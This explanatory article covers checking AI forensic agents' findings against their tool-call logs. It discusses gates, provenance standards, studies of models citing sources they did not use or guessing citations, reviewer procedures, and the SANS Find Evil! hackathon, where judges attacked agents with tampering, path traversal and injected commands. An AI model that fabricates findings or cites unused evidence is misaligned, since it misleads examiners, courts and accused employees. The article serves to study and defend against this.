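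Mulder's server looks up each cited identifier in its audit log and rejects the finding if the call doesn't exist. The project says this makes findings with fabricated citations "structurally impossible to submit". This is true of invented calls, but the agent can still cite a real call that has nothing to do with the claim. A check like this should also confirm that the call belongs to the same case and returned a result before the agent submitted the finding. Otherwise the agent could cite a call on another client's disk image, or one interrupted by a power cut.

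Valhuntir's existence gate ranks the records that support a finding by their source. Calls in an MCP log are the most trusted, followed by commands that a Claude Code hook captured, and then by shell commands that the agent itself listed as support. Valhuntir rejects a finding only if it has none of the three. The self-reported commands warrant caution because the agent's own report is the only evidence that they ran.

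A slightly stronger variant compares the names in the agent's text with the tool outputs. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the causes of system failures and receives all its data through five typed tools. If the agent mentions an identifier that no earlier call returned, it must have made it up, and a program can detect this from the MCP record. A forensic system could check file names and IP addresses the same way, with an exception for names that the client supplied. This check would still miss a real address attached to the wrong event.

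### How a value gate works in practice

The value gate needs the stored output and a locator, so it takes more work to build. In witness, software parses each tool's output into records with named fields. Each claim must have the form "field F of record R has value V". The program rereads R and compares its value with the claimed one, without using a language model. If the comparison fails, the program does not add the claim to the list of findings.

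On saved outputs from the compromised machine, this caught errors that an existence gate lets through. One test claim gave a process's parent as 1233, but the record had 1332. Another called process 2676 malware.exe and cited its real record, which contained a different name.

Small differences in text complicate exact comparison. The memory tool Volatility cuts long program names short, so the record contains "subject_srv.ex", and witness rejects a claim about subject_srv.exe because the final "e" is an inference. It accepts "Sysmon64.exe" for "sysmon64.exe", since Windows ignores case in file names, and notes the difference. It keeps 00417 distinct from 417 because leading zeros may be part of an account number. While writing 120 test attacks, the developer found that an earlier version had treated 3720 as equal to the same number written in full-width digits, which are separate characters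 used in East Asian text. He also found that a line break in an evidence file's path could insert a false heading into the report and make rejected findings appear under it. An intruder can choose file names, so both the comparison and the report have to treat text from the evidence as hostile.

The developer also ran 1,083 claims through the program. It admitted all 519 that the evidence supported and refused the other 564. He chose the 29 kinds of claim himself and repeated them across records from two machines, so this was closer to a software test than to a trial on an unknown case. Neither machine had a connection to a foreign public address, so the test couldn't show whether witness would accept such a connection as a real outside control server.

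False findings get past a value gate in several ways:

- **The conclusion is wrong.** In the developer's other example, a process really had connected to 172.16.4.10, and the agent called this an outside control server. Every quoted value was right, but the address was private and belonged to the company's proxy.
- **The values come from different rows.** An agent could quote sync.exe from one row and the run time of another program from the next. Both quotations would pass, so the gate should require them to share a row.
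- **The sentence contains more than the quotations.** "The suspect ran sync.exe at 14:02:11" has the same two quoted values as F-001, and neither is evidence of who was at the keyboard.

A finding that something is absent needs separate treatment because there is no value to quote. If the agent reports that no Prefetch file exists for wipe.exe, the record should include the search, its empty result, and the fact that the parser decoded all 180 files. A program can repeat the search over the raw output, but it can't decide whether the missing file is significant, since Windows may have deleted an old one.

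witness deals with some wrong conclusions through a further check. For each type of finding, the developer specified what evidence would refute it. A claim that a process contains injected code fails if Volatility's detector for such code ran and found nothing in that process. If nobody ran the detector, witness refuses the claim as well and names the tool that would settle it. An equivalent rule for F-002 would refuse "wipe.exe ran" if ShimCache were the only source. But somebody has to write each rule in advance, and the unusual findings that matter most in a case are the least likely to have one.

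Stricter gates also reject some true findings. For example, witness rejects www.venetodns.trade, which its developer considers the real server. This is the right choice for a court report, but an incident responder who has to block the intruder's traffic right away would want to know about an unproven address. It would be sensible to list rejected claims separately as leads, with the reason for each rejection.

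### PROV and CASE

A developer doesn't have to invent names for all these links. PROV is a general standard from W3C for describing where data came from. Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness (2013), in *PROV-O*, define its terms for use on the web. PROV distinguishes entities such as files, activities that use or create them, and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible. Most of the links in the invented case have an equivalent:

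| Link | Term in PROV |
|---|---|
| c-002 read the disk image | used |
| c-002 produced the raw output | wasGeneratedBy |
| The run time in F-001 is a quotation from that output | wasQuotedFrom |
| F-003 rests on F-001 and F-002 | wasDerivedFrom |
| Revision 2 of F-002 replaces revision 1 | wasRevisionOf |
| The examiner's review ended a withdrawn finding | wasInvalidatedBy |

PROV has a term for an entity's location but doesn't define how to describe one, so developers must choose the locator's format themselves. It also has no equivalent of a gate, so anyone can record a value as a quotation even if it doesn't occur in the source.

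CASE is a vocabulary for exchanging data about digital investigations. It describes each step as an investigative action, and its developers have written queries that translate these actions into PROV. A worked example, *Urgent Evidence*, includes a query that lists everyone involved in handling an exhibit. CASE would be useful for sending an agent's findings to another laboratory whose software can read the format. For the log itself, plain fields like those above are easier to check, and a program can convert them to CASE later.

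### When a cited label has no binding

Yun and colleagues studied missing bindings in saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing attacks on agents. Three models had acted as the agent. Before each action, the agent had to explain itself and list the labels of the inputs it relied on. The researchers took 96 runs, half of which had an attacker's text planted in a document, and used a fixed rule to pick one action and one value from each. They found nothing suitable in 32 runs, which left 64 cases.

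Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read packets of evidence about each case. The main question was which earlier records both contained the value and were among those the agent had cited. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified:

```
H = the earlier records that contain the value
B = the labels the agent cited
m = the table that links each label to a record
J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B}
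```

The symbol ∩ means that J contains only the records in both sets. A reader can find H by searching the tool log, but computing J requires m.

In the paper's example, an agent paying a bill opened a file, and the result, stored as act-01.result, contained the recipient's account number. In its next action, the agent sent money to that account and cited "in-3". Sonnet answered that in-3 was act-01.result, both when the packet included the table, which has a row linking the two, and when the researchers had removed the table. The answer was correct both times, but it was supported only when the table was included, because otherwise "in-3" could just as well have meant the customer's request or some other document.

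In 36 of the 64 cases a reader could answer without the table, for instance because the agent had cited nothing. The other 28 required it:

| Reader | Table in the packet | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
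| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were also wrong, but didn't include an unsupported claim.

Scoring only correctness would have missed most of the improvement. Over all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to 49, and the number that the evidence in the packet justified from 26 to 49. For Luna, the first number rose from 43 to 49 and the second from 38 to 49.

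Guessing worked so often because the value usually occurred in few places and agents mostly cited a record that contained it. In four of the 28 cases, however, the table showed that none of the records the agent cited contained the value. These are the citations a forensic reviewer most needs to catch, and a reader who assumes the agent cited sensibly will miss them.

The labels seem to have prompted the guesses. In a separate comparison, when the readers received only the tool log, without the agent's explanation or its labels, both declined to name a cited source in all 64 cases. When the packet included the explanation, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28.

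Asking a second model would not have helped much, because in 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Switching to long random labels didn't solve the problem either. Luna's unsupported answers in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still gave 26. The operator has to keep the table whichever kind of label the agent uses.

Even with the table, the readers gave 58 wrong answers out of 256 across both kinds of label. In 21 of these they declined although the evidence was sufficient, and in 26 they named an extra record. All the extra records existed, so an existence gate would have passed them.

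The researchers also wrote a simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels in the table. It made no errors in any condition. This is unsurprising because the researchers had derived the reference answers with the same rules, but it shows that the question requires only a search and a lookup. An operator should use a program for that job and keep the model for questions that need judgement.

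The study is small, with all its cases coming from one simulated bank and only 13 tasks. No human investigators took part, so it doesn't show that a binding table would help them or save them time. The researchers removed the table themselves, and it is unknown how often real logs lack one. They also chose Sonnet as the second reader after seeing Luna's results, and each model answered only once per condition.

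Giving each task equal weight, they estimate that the table increased justified answers by 31.5 percentage points for Sonnet (interval 14.9 to 51.0) and 14.4 points for Luna (interval 0.3 to 30.0). They call these intervals exploratory, and with the random labels Luna's interval included zero. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, especially for Luna. The case for keeping the table doesn't depend on that size, though, because without the table people can guess at the citation but can't check it.

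### Whether the model used the source it cited

A complete binding table shows which record the agent cited, but not whether the agent used that record to reach its claim. Researchers call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model drew on the source. A citation is correct but unfaithful if, for example, the model writes down a fact it remembers from training and then finds a document that supports it.

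Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. The model answered questions from five numbered passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still among the five.

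They repeated this for nearly 2,000 claims on four sets of questions. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of the claims on the three sets that use Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on the fourth, which uses other web pages. The abstract gives the Wikipedia result as roughly one citation in seven, but the three sets combined give about one in eight. Three agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no better overall.

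The test has a weakness because the altered cartoon passage did contain words that support the answer, so citing it was careless but not entirely wrong. The experiment measures how easily a few matching words lead a model to cite a passage, which may differ from how often a model cites a source it never used. Still, matching words are common in forensic outputs. The name sync.exe could appear in the Prefetch rows, ShimCache and the event log, and an agent that has read all three might cite any of them.

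An examiner can't tell from an audit log whether a model took a fact from a document or from memory, because the log records a single run. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), the model can produce identical text in both cases, so its input and output alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The paper instead uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the citation changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which an examiner who uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't have.

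She could remove the source and run the agent again. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores this separately from the correctness of the answer and of the citations. If the agent still reports 14:02:11 without the output of c-002, it can't have needed that output. But the test is ambiguous when several outputs contain the same time, because the agent may have read it in c-002 the first time and in c-004 the second. Agents also don't behave identically from run to run. In an earlier experiment, Yun and colleagues had only one case suitable for this test, an unauthorised action by an agent. The action didn't recur in two repeats without the source, but it didn't recur in two unchanged repeats either, so they learned nothing about the source's effect.

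For most forensic findings, only correctness matters. If the row for sync.exe contains 14:02:11, it supports F-001, whatever led the model to write the finding. Faithfulness matters when someone makes a claim about the agent's reasoning, for example that it considered the event log before it accused an employee. The examiner can avoid making such a claim by accident if she writes that c-002 supports F-001 rather than that the agent based F-001 on c-002. PROV's terms "wasDerivedFrom" and "wasQuotedFrom" are a little risky because they describe how something came about, and the log's only evidence of that is the agent's own statement.

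## How a reviewer checks a report against the log

Links between findings and tool calls help only if somebody follows them. Suppose the other side in the invented case hires a second examiner to review the report. She receives the report, the finding records, the log, the stored outputs and a copy of the disk image, and she gets the anchor and the gateway's public key from other sources. Her review has seven steps:

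1. Recompute the chain and compare its head with the anchor.
2. Look for missing sequence numbers and for calls without a result.
3. Look up every call identifier that a finding cites.
4. Recompute the digests of the stored outputs.
5. Find the quoted value at its locator.
6. Re-run the tool on a read-only copy of the evidence.
7. Judge whether the output supports the claim.

The order of the steps matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. If somebody has swapped the parser's output for another file, the presence of 14:02:11 in that file doesn't support the report. A program can do the first five steps for every finding in the report. Re-running a tool takes machine time and some preparation, and the last step needs an examiner.

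### The log before the findings

The reviewer recomputes the chain with her own verifier. Suppose the gateway sent its latest digest to a timestamp authority at 10:30 on 9 March, just after the agent stopped. If her result matches that digest, nobody has changed the records of the four calls since then. If it doesn't match, she tries any digests timestamped earlier in the run. She can still use the entries covered by the latest one that matches.

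The reviewer next checks the sequence numbers for gaps. To protect private material, an operator may hand over only some entries, each with a Merkle proof. If the reviewer receives entries 3, 4, 5 and 9, she knows that at least five others exist and can ask what they contain. She also looks for open calls, which have a request but no result, because they contain no output to support a finding that cites them.

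No finding cites calls c-001 and c-004. Call c-001 only hashed the image, but the reviewer makes a note to read the event log output of c-004 herself.

### Following F-001 to its row

In finding F-001, the agent reports that sync.exe ran at 14:02:11 UTC on 3 March 2026 and cites call c-002. That call is in the log, belongs to this case, and returned a result before the agent submitted the finding. The evidence file's recorded digest is a94c…, and the reviewer gets the same value from her own copy of the image.

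This match confirms that they had the same image, but not that the image came from the right computer. Yun and colleagues likewise note that in agent logs generally, digests reveal alterations, but the authenticity of the source and the chain of custody need a separate check. For that check, the reviewer has to read the paperwork from the seizure and the imaging.

She then hashes the stored 6-megabyte output and gets 51d0…. She reapplies the delivery rule, summary-v3, and hashes the result, which gives e20b…. Both digests match the record. In the row for SYNC.EXE-8C41D2F7.pf, the program's name and last run time match the quotations in the finding record. The row is also in the delivered output, so the gateway sent it on for the model.

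F-001 could still be true if it failed a check at this stage. If the operator had lost the stored output, the reviewer could run the parser herself and might well get 14:02:11. She should then report the time as her own result, since the agent's work no longer supports it. Yun and colleagues also suggest noting which records a reviewer had when she reached her verdict. If the operator finds the missing output a month later, the finding becomes supported even though the report hasn't changed.

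### Running the parser again

The reviewer opens the image read-only and re-runs the command from the log, using the parser whose program file has the digest 7be1…. She then recomputes the image's digest to confirm that nothing changed. The digest of her raw output differs from the earlier one, but the digest of the normalised output is c3e8…, as before.

Of the first six steps, only this one can expose an output that someone invented before anchoring the log. The invented file would have a valid digest in a valid chain, but running the parser on the image wouldn't produce it.

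Running the same parser again can't expose a bug in it, because the bug will produce the same wrong time twice. To find the bug, the reviewer needs a second parser by a different developer, preferably one that uses a different decoding library. Microsoft's *Guidance for Incident Responders*, a set of short guides to Windows artefacts, tells examiners never to rely on a single tool for browser history, and the advice is just as sensible for Prefetch.

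A second parser can also show which time the first one reported. Windows monitors a program for roughly its first ten seconds before it finishes writing the Prefetch file, so the file's modification time can be up to about ten seconds later than the program's start. If one parser gave 14:02:11 and the other 14:02:19, the reviewer would suspect that the second parser had reported the modification time.

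Both parsers give 14:02:11, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. F-001 passes because Microsoft describes Prefetch as generally reliable evidence of execution, and the claim is just that the program ran at that time. The reviewer might add that the time comes from the suspect computer's clock, which could have been wrong.

### Why F-002 fails

Finding F-002 is "wipe.exe ran", and it cites c-003, the ShimCache parser. The chain is intact, the call is real, the output has the recorded digest, and the row for wipe.exe is at the locator. Rerunning the parser produces the same row, and so does running a second parser. F-002 has passed all six steps before the judgement, as F-001 did.

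It still fails, because Microsoft confirms that on Windows 10 or later, a ShimCache entry proves only that a file exists, or once existed, at a certain location. Windows may add an entry for a file that was merely visible in an Explorer window, so someone could have produced the row for wipe.exe just by opening its folder.

The timestamp in the row can also mislead, because it records when the file was last modified. An agent could write "wipe.exe ran at 13:40", quote a 13:40 timestamp that does appear in the ShimCache output, and still be wrong about whether the program ran and when.

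Forensic tools can make this mistake more likely. Ray (2025) explains in *ShimCache and AmCache Forensic Analysis 2026* that a common parser now reads an execution flag from the last four bytes of each entry on Windows 10 and later. He considers a value of 1 a strong sign that the program ran, but not proof on its own. The documentation for *Windows.Registry.AppCompatCache* in Velociraptor, another forensic tool, states only that a flag of 1 "indicates execution". Sources also disagree about whether older versions of Windows had the flag. Magnet Forensics' *ShimCache vs AmCache* says the flag ended with Windows XP, while Microsoft says that Windows 7 to 8.1 had one.

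Microsoft and Ray agree on the point that decides F-002, so the reviewer should treat the flag as a lead. But if the parser in c-003 prints "Yes" in a column headed "Executed", the agent can quote that value exactly, and comparing the texts will show no mismatch.

She can look for better evidence in the outputs she already has:

- **Prefetch.** Suppose the stored output of c-002 has no row for wipe.exe. Windows keeps up to 1,024 Prefetch files and this folder held only 180, so the limit probably doesn't explain the absence. Somebody could still have deleted the file. On Windows Server, where Prefetch is off by default, its absence would mean very little.
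- **The event log.** If the output of c-004 recorded wipe.exe starting, it would support the claim, but F-002 doesn't cite that call.

Windows has other records that none of the four calls read. Its resource monitor, SRUM, lists programs that ran and the accounts that ran them, but gives only a rough time. UserAssist, a list in each user's part of the registry, includes how long a program's window was in focus, and Microsoft accepts a value above zero as proof that the program ran. The list's run count is less reliable because it also goes up when a user right-clicks a program in the Start menu and selects "Open file location", which doesn't run the program.

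The reviewer can examine these records on her own copy of the image, but what she finds there doesn't count as support for the report under review. As it stands, F-002 supports at most the weaker claim that wipe.exe was present. Before accepting even that claim, she should read the path in the row, because Ray notes that ShimCache also lists programs on USB devices and network drives. A path on drive E: might mean the file was never on the computer's own disk.

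### Which check catches which error

The two findings cover only some of the possible errors. This table adds the others, with examples from the same case. The last column shows whether the log, its stored outputs and its anchor are enough to reveal each error.

| Error | Example | What catches it | Enough to check the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call never made | F-001 cites c-005 | Looking up the identifier | Yes |
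| Value absent | F-001 gives the time as 14:20:11 | Searching the output of c-002 | Yes |
| Wrong locator | F-001 points to another program's row | Comparing the quotations with that row | Yes |
| Altered log | The operator edits c-002 in June | Comparing the chain with the March anchor | Yes |
| Overstated inference | "wipe.exe ran", from ShimCache alone | An examiner who knows the artefact | **No** |
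| Faulty tool | The parser shows every time an hour late | A second, independent parser | **No** |
| Falsely written log | The gateway records an invented output and then anchors it | Re-running the parser on the image | **No** |
| Omitted evidence | The agent never reads SRUM | A fresh examination of the image | **No** |

Re-running tools exposes false outputs in the log, but not a false account of how an output was produced. If the operator ran the parser by hand and had the gateway log the call as the agent's, the output would be genuine and a second run would confirm it.

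Omitted evidence is harder still to check, because it isn't in the report. A reviewer can use the log to find calls the report doesn't cite and obvious sources that no call opened, but the log doesn't show how much the agent missed. On the SANS results page for its hackathon, one judge reports that the winning agent found 119 of 143 artefacts of compromise on a test image. He could give that figure only because he knew the total, which nobody knows in a real case.

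### How many bad findings a sample misses

A long report tempts a reviewer to check a few findings and trust the rest. Suppose a report has 40 findings, three of them unsupported, and she draws ten at random. She misses the problem entirely if all three are among the 30 she didn't draw. The chance is 30 in 40 for one of them, then 29 in 39 for another, then 28 in 38 for the last:

(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 24,360 / 59,280 ≈ 41%

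Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Unsupported findings among 40 | Chance of missing all with 10 drawn | With 20 drawn | With 25 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 41% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.02% | Under 0.001% |

A random sample of ten findings will therefore usually expose a report in which a quarter of the findings are unsupported, roughly the rate in the Android study described earlier, but it is likely to miss a single false accusation in an otherwise careful report. Even a clean sample doesn't rule out a high error rate. If 9 of a report's 40 findings were unsupported, a random sample of ten would still contain only supported findings about 5 percent of the time.

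A reviewer who catches one unsupported finding in a sample may still miss others. If three findings are unsupported and the reviewer draws ten, the chance of drawing all three is about 1 percent. If the sample contains even one unsupported finding, the reviewer should read the rest of the findings too.

A program can look up 40 identifiers and compare 40 quotations almost as easily as ten, and more reliably than the language models in the study of missing bindings, so the reviewer doesn't need to sample for these mechanical steps. Her time is better spent on inferences. If 12 of the 40 findings are inferred, she can read all 12 with their outputs, then check a random sample of the 28 that the agent labelled as observed to test whether the labels are right.

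The reviewer should draw her sample of findings only after the operator has handed over the report, so that nobody can prepare those findings in advance. She should also read every finding that could decide the case, whether or not it is in the sample.

### Whether people open the citations

Leaving the inferences to a person works only if she looks at the evidence, and most users of ordinary chatbots don't. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Some answers came with one or five links, and for some participants the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without, even when the links were random. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

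Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10 percent. They had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others, probably because people check answers they already doubt.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found the same effect in a larger experiment, with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised trust in AI search results, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. But Ding and colleagues found that random links raised trust less than relevant ones, so people may notice a link that looks out of place. A wrong reference is harder to notice in a forensic report, because c-003 looks as plausible as c-002.

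Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't seem to change their habits much either. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet the students hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked about 12 percent. These percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

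Citations can still help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that participants opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. It suggests that the sources, which the researchers had picked for their quality, may have helped by looking credible. A call identifier can't help in this way because it doesn't indicate whether the artefact behind it is reliable.

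### What to put in front of the reviewer

If few people open a citation, the review software can show the evidence automatically. An experiment at Australia's national science agency suggests what to show. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

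| What participants saw | Answers accepted | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds | About 26% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds | About 19% |
| An AI explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds | About 60% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant. People with the AI explanation approved nearly every answer, so they rejected few right answers but accepted many wrong ones.

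The experiment tested explanations under fairly unfavorable conditions. The researchers told the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. A neutral explanation might do less harm. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and Irons and colleagues expect professionals to be less easily persuaded.

Still, an agent's account of why F-002 is true is also a justification, so a reviewer would do better to see the ShimCache row before the agent's reasoning. She should also have the full output available. When an answer combined several facts, people who had the whole article judged it more accurately than people who had the AI explanation. They were also slightly more accurate than people who had passages, though that difference could be chance.

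*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar display for data about visitors to an online shop. When a user points at a figure in the chatbot's answer, a panel opens with the filters and calculations behind it. In a first experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of claims, all of which were correct, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.55 with the panel, 2.44 with program code and 0.93 with no explanation. More than half of the people who saw code had little or no programming experience, so the code probably reassured many people who couldn't check it.

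In a second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong, and people with the panel rated the wrong claims lower than the other two groups did. But the panel marked each error in red, so the result shows that people believe software that has already found an error. It is little evidence of whether they would have found the error themselves.

This is a problem for F-002, which would pass every automatic check. If the review software puts a green tick beside it, a hurried reader will probably take the tick as approval of the claim. A label such as "quoted text found in c-003; inference not reviewed" is less likely to mislead.

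Direct evidence about investigators is scarce. Yun and colleagues cite a study by Michelet and Breitinger, which found that forensic reports written with AI assistance contained inaccuracies and added material, so a person had to review the text before using it. The hackathon's judges traced findings back to raw artefacts, but their job was to test the agents, and an examiner with a deadline may be less thorough. A laboratory could test its own reviewers by putting a few altered findings in practice reports and counting how many they catch.

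### Re-running the agent

A reviewer can rerun the Prefetch parser to test one output, or rerun the whole agent to test whether it reaches the same conclusions from the same disk. If the results differ, the reviewer should interpret the difference according to which was rerun.

A parser should decode the same image the same way every time. If the normalised outputs differ, the reviewer needs an explanation, and tampering is one possible cause. An agent, however, may choose other tools or stop earlier on its second run, and this alone does not suggest that anyone falsified the first log. Yun and colleagues set their models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seed where they could, but warn that models on a provider's servers may still vary. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time a case reaches court.

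Repeated runs help a reviewer find weak conclusions. Suppose the agent reports in all five runs that sync.exe ran, but reports an outside control server in only two. The reviewer should compare what the agent read in those two runs with what it read in the other three. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because an agent that reaches a conclusion only 60 percent of the time will still reach it in all five runs about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵).

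Repeated runs of a model can all agree on a false conclusion. If the model wrongly treats a ShimCache entry as proof of execution, it may report "wipe.exe ran" every time. Five identical reports from one model are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Using a different model is a somewhat better check, but both models may have learned the same misconception from similar forensic handbooks.

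The operator should send every repetition through the gateway and disclose all of them. If an agent wrongly accuses an employee in one run out of five, an operator who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one report with the accusation.

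## What the 2026 forensic agent trials showed

Between 15 April and 15 June 2026, developers built forensic agents for Find Evil!, the SANS hackathon. Practising incident responders then ran the agents, attacked their safeguards and traced findings back to the evidence. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) calls the exercise the largest practitioner evaluation of such agents to date. Most of the figures and nearly all the praise come from SANS, which has a stake in the outcome. It organised the challenge, its chief of research wrote the baseline that every team had to extend, and it distributes winning agents with its own workstation.

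### The log as an entry requirement

SANS Institute asked each team for eight components and eliminated any team that left one out. One of the eight was the agent's execution log, whose required contents depended on the design:

| Design | Required log |
|---|---|
| One agent | Tool executions, with timestamps and token usage |
| Several agents | Messages between the agents, with timestamps |
| An agent that repeats a task until it meets set criteria | A trace of each round, showing how the approach changed |

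Every design had to let judges trace any finding to the tool execution that produced it. Judges also scored this traceability as "audit trail quality", one of six criteria. The other five were autonomous execution (which decided ties), accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, guardrails, and usability and documentation.

The rules did not require digests, a hash chain or other protection against later edits, so an ordinary debugging trace could qualify if it connected findings to calls. That was reasonable for a contest, because the judges had the agent and could run it again, but opposing counsel may have only the log and would need more than a debugging trace.

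Teams also had to explain which of their guardrails were architectural and which depended on the prompt. A server that has no function for writing files is an architectural guardrail, while an instruction not to write files is a prompt-based one. Teams that relied on instructions had to document what happened when the model did not follow them.

SANS Institute pointed entrants to Valhuntir as an example of the quality to meet or exceed. Valhuntir logs every MCP call and leaves the approval of findings to a human. But its *sift-mcp* carries a warning that the system will more than likely hallucinate if users just tell it to "Find Evil", the two words Lee typed in his stage demonstration. Valhuntir's developers want a person to guide the investigation, whereas the hackathon's goal was an agent that could investigate without one.

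### Three rounds of judging

The challenge drew 4,413 registered participants and 291 submissions. The 123 "finalists" were all the submissions that qualified for judging. The other 168 did not meet the entry requirements.

SANS Institute describes three rounds:

1. Ninety practitioners ran the agents on real case data. They produced 1,775 evaluations, with more than 10,000 scores on individual criteria.
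2. Judges tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation. They used tampering, file paths that lead out of the permitted folder, and commands smuggled into a tool's inputs.
3. Judges reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to raw artefacts. Claims that they couldn't regenerate didn't count.

The third round is the most informative because it used a new disk. A team can tune its agent to the sample images until it performs well only on them, but even correct answers written into the prompt would not have helped on a new disk.

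On average, each entry received about 14 evaluations and each judge completed about 20. Mulder, the winner, takes a little over an hour to work through a practice case with its best model. If every evaluation had included a run that long, each judge would have needed roughly a day of computing time. This is possible, but some evaluations were probably shorter tests, and SANS's totals don't separate them from full investigations.

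SANS Institute (2026) acknowledges that no rubric existed for grading an autonomous forensic investigation, so the judges devised their own methods, and several wrote software to check the agents. This probably made individual reviews more thorough, but two judges could have held similar agents to different standards. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what experienced practitioners found convincing than of how accurate each agent was.

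Almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter the evidence. Read-only access protects the disk image from the agent but doesn't make the agent's report true, so SANS's conclusion that fabrication was "effectively ruled out" doesn't follow. Even a rule that every finding must trace to a real artefact would allow "wipe.exe ran" in the invented case, because the ShimCache row is real.

### How the five winners connect findings to evidence

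SANS published some test results for the winners, mostly recall and precision. Recall is the share of the known traces or attacks that an agent found. Precision is the share of its reported findings that were correct.

| Agent | How the model works with the evidence | How a finding leads back to it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulder (first) | 145 typed functions, no shell | It must cite a call that exists in the log | 119 of 143 artefacts found on a judge's test image |
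| TRUDI (second) | More than 250 tools, with over 15 checks on the server | Through logs of causal chains | An eight-host case, without a score |
| Camel (third) | Code that the model writes, run in a sandbox | To the exact script and command | A multi-host case, without a score |
| FindEvil (fourth) | 45 typed functions for Linux evidence | It must resolve to a real artefact | 98.6% recall on 552 attacks |
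| Protocol SIFT++ (fifth) | An investigator, and a "Skeptic" that reruns tools | It must resolve to a real artefact, and runs can be replayed | Precision and recall of 1.00 on the public M57 case |

SANS Institute describes the winners in general as having read-only evidence, typed tools, no shell and a SHA-256 audit chain. This doesn't fully fit Mulder, which hashes its outputs with BLAKE2b. Its own description mentions an append-only log but no chain linking the records. A prize therefore doesn't guarantee tamper evidence, and anyone who needs it would need to check the particular agent's log.

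Mulder makes it hard for the agent to bypass the log. It disables all of Claude Code's built-in tools, including the shell and those for reading and writing files, so the agent can reach the evidence only through Mulder's MCP functions. The server also checks that each timestamp in a finding has a valid format and blanks any that looks fabricated, but a wrong time in a valid format could still get through.

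Camel gives the model more freedom by letting it write code that uses a library of typed forensic functions and runs in a sandbox. According to one judge, a reviewer can trace a finding to the exact script and command, but then has to read the script.

FindEvil restricts its own developers as well as the model. A program analyses the structure of the agent's source code and enforces read-only access before any investigation starts. The team backed this with 102 security tests, found two flaws in its guardrails during development and published the fixes. Architectural guardrails are code, so they can contain bugs. FindEvil had a recall of 98.6 percent, missing about eight of the 552 attacks, but SANS does not report how many false alarms it raised.

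Another judge praised an entry that kept its HMAC key away from the agent, so the agent "physically cannot forge a verdict", although the operator still could forge one.

### Mulder's 773 calls

SANS highlights one Mulder investigation with 773 logged tool calls across 11 systems and 120 gigabytes of evidence. Mulder reports 1,508 calls over 336 minutes for an investigation that also covered 11 systems and 120 gigabytes. Neither source explains the difference, but these were most likely two separate runs, perhaps with different versions of the software.

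If so, the number of calls is a poor measure of how thorough an investigation was. An agent can repeat failed searches, or use ten calls to retrieve what another agent retrieves in one. The totals are more useful for estimating the reviewer's workload. At two minutes per call, she would need about 26 hours to read 773 calls and 50 hours to read 1,508, so she has to start from the findings and trace them to the relevant calls.

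Mulder and TRUDI are due to ship with the SIFT Workstation, according to SANS's results page, but according to its press release, all five winners are already installed. Either way, many examiners will soon have these agents without looking for them, since people download the workstation about 60,000 times a year.

### Findings that the agents withdrew

The judges particularly liked agents that revised their conclusions. TRUDI received an incident briefing that contained planted indicators, or supposed traces of the intruder. At call 54 it ran a command to look for them, got an empty result and rejected the briefing. The log let a judge identify the call where this happened and check that the command was right.

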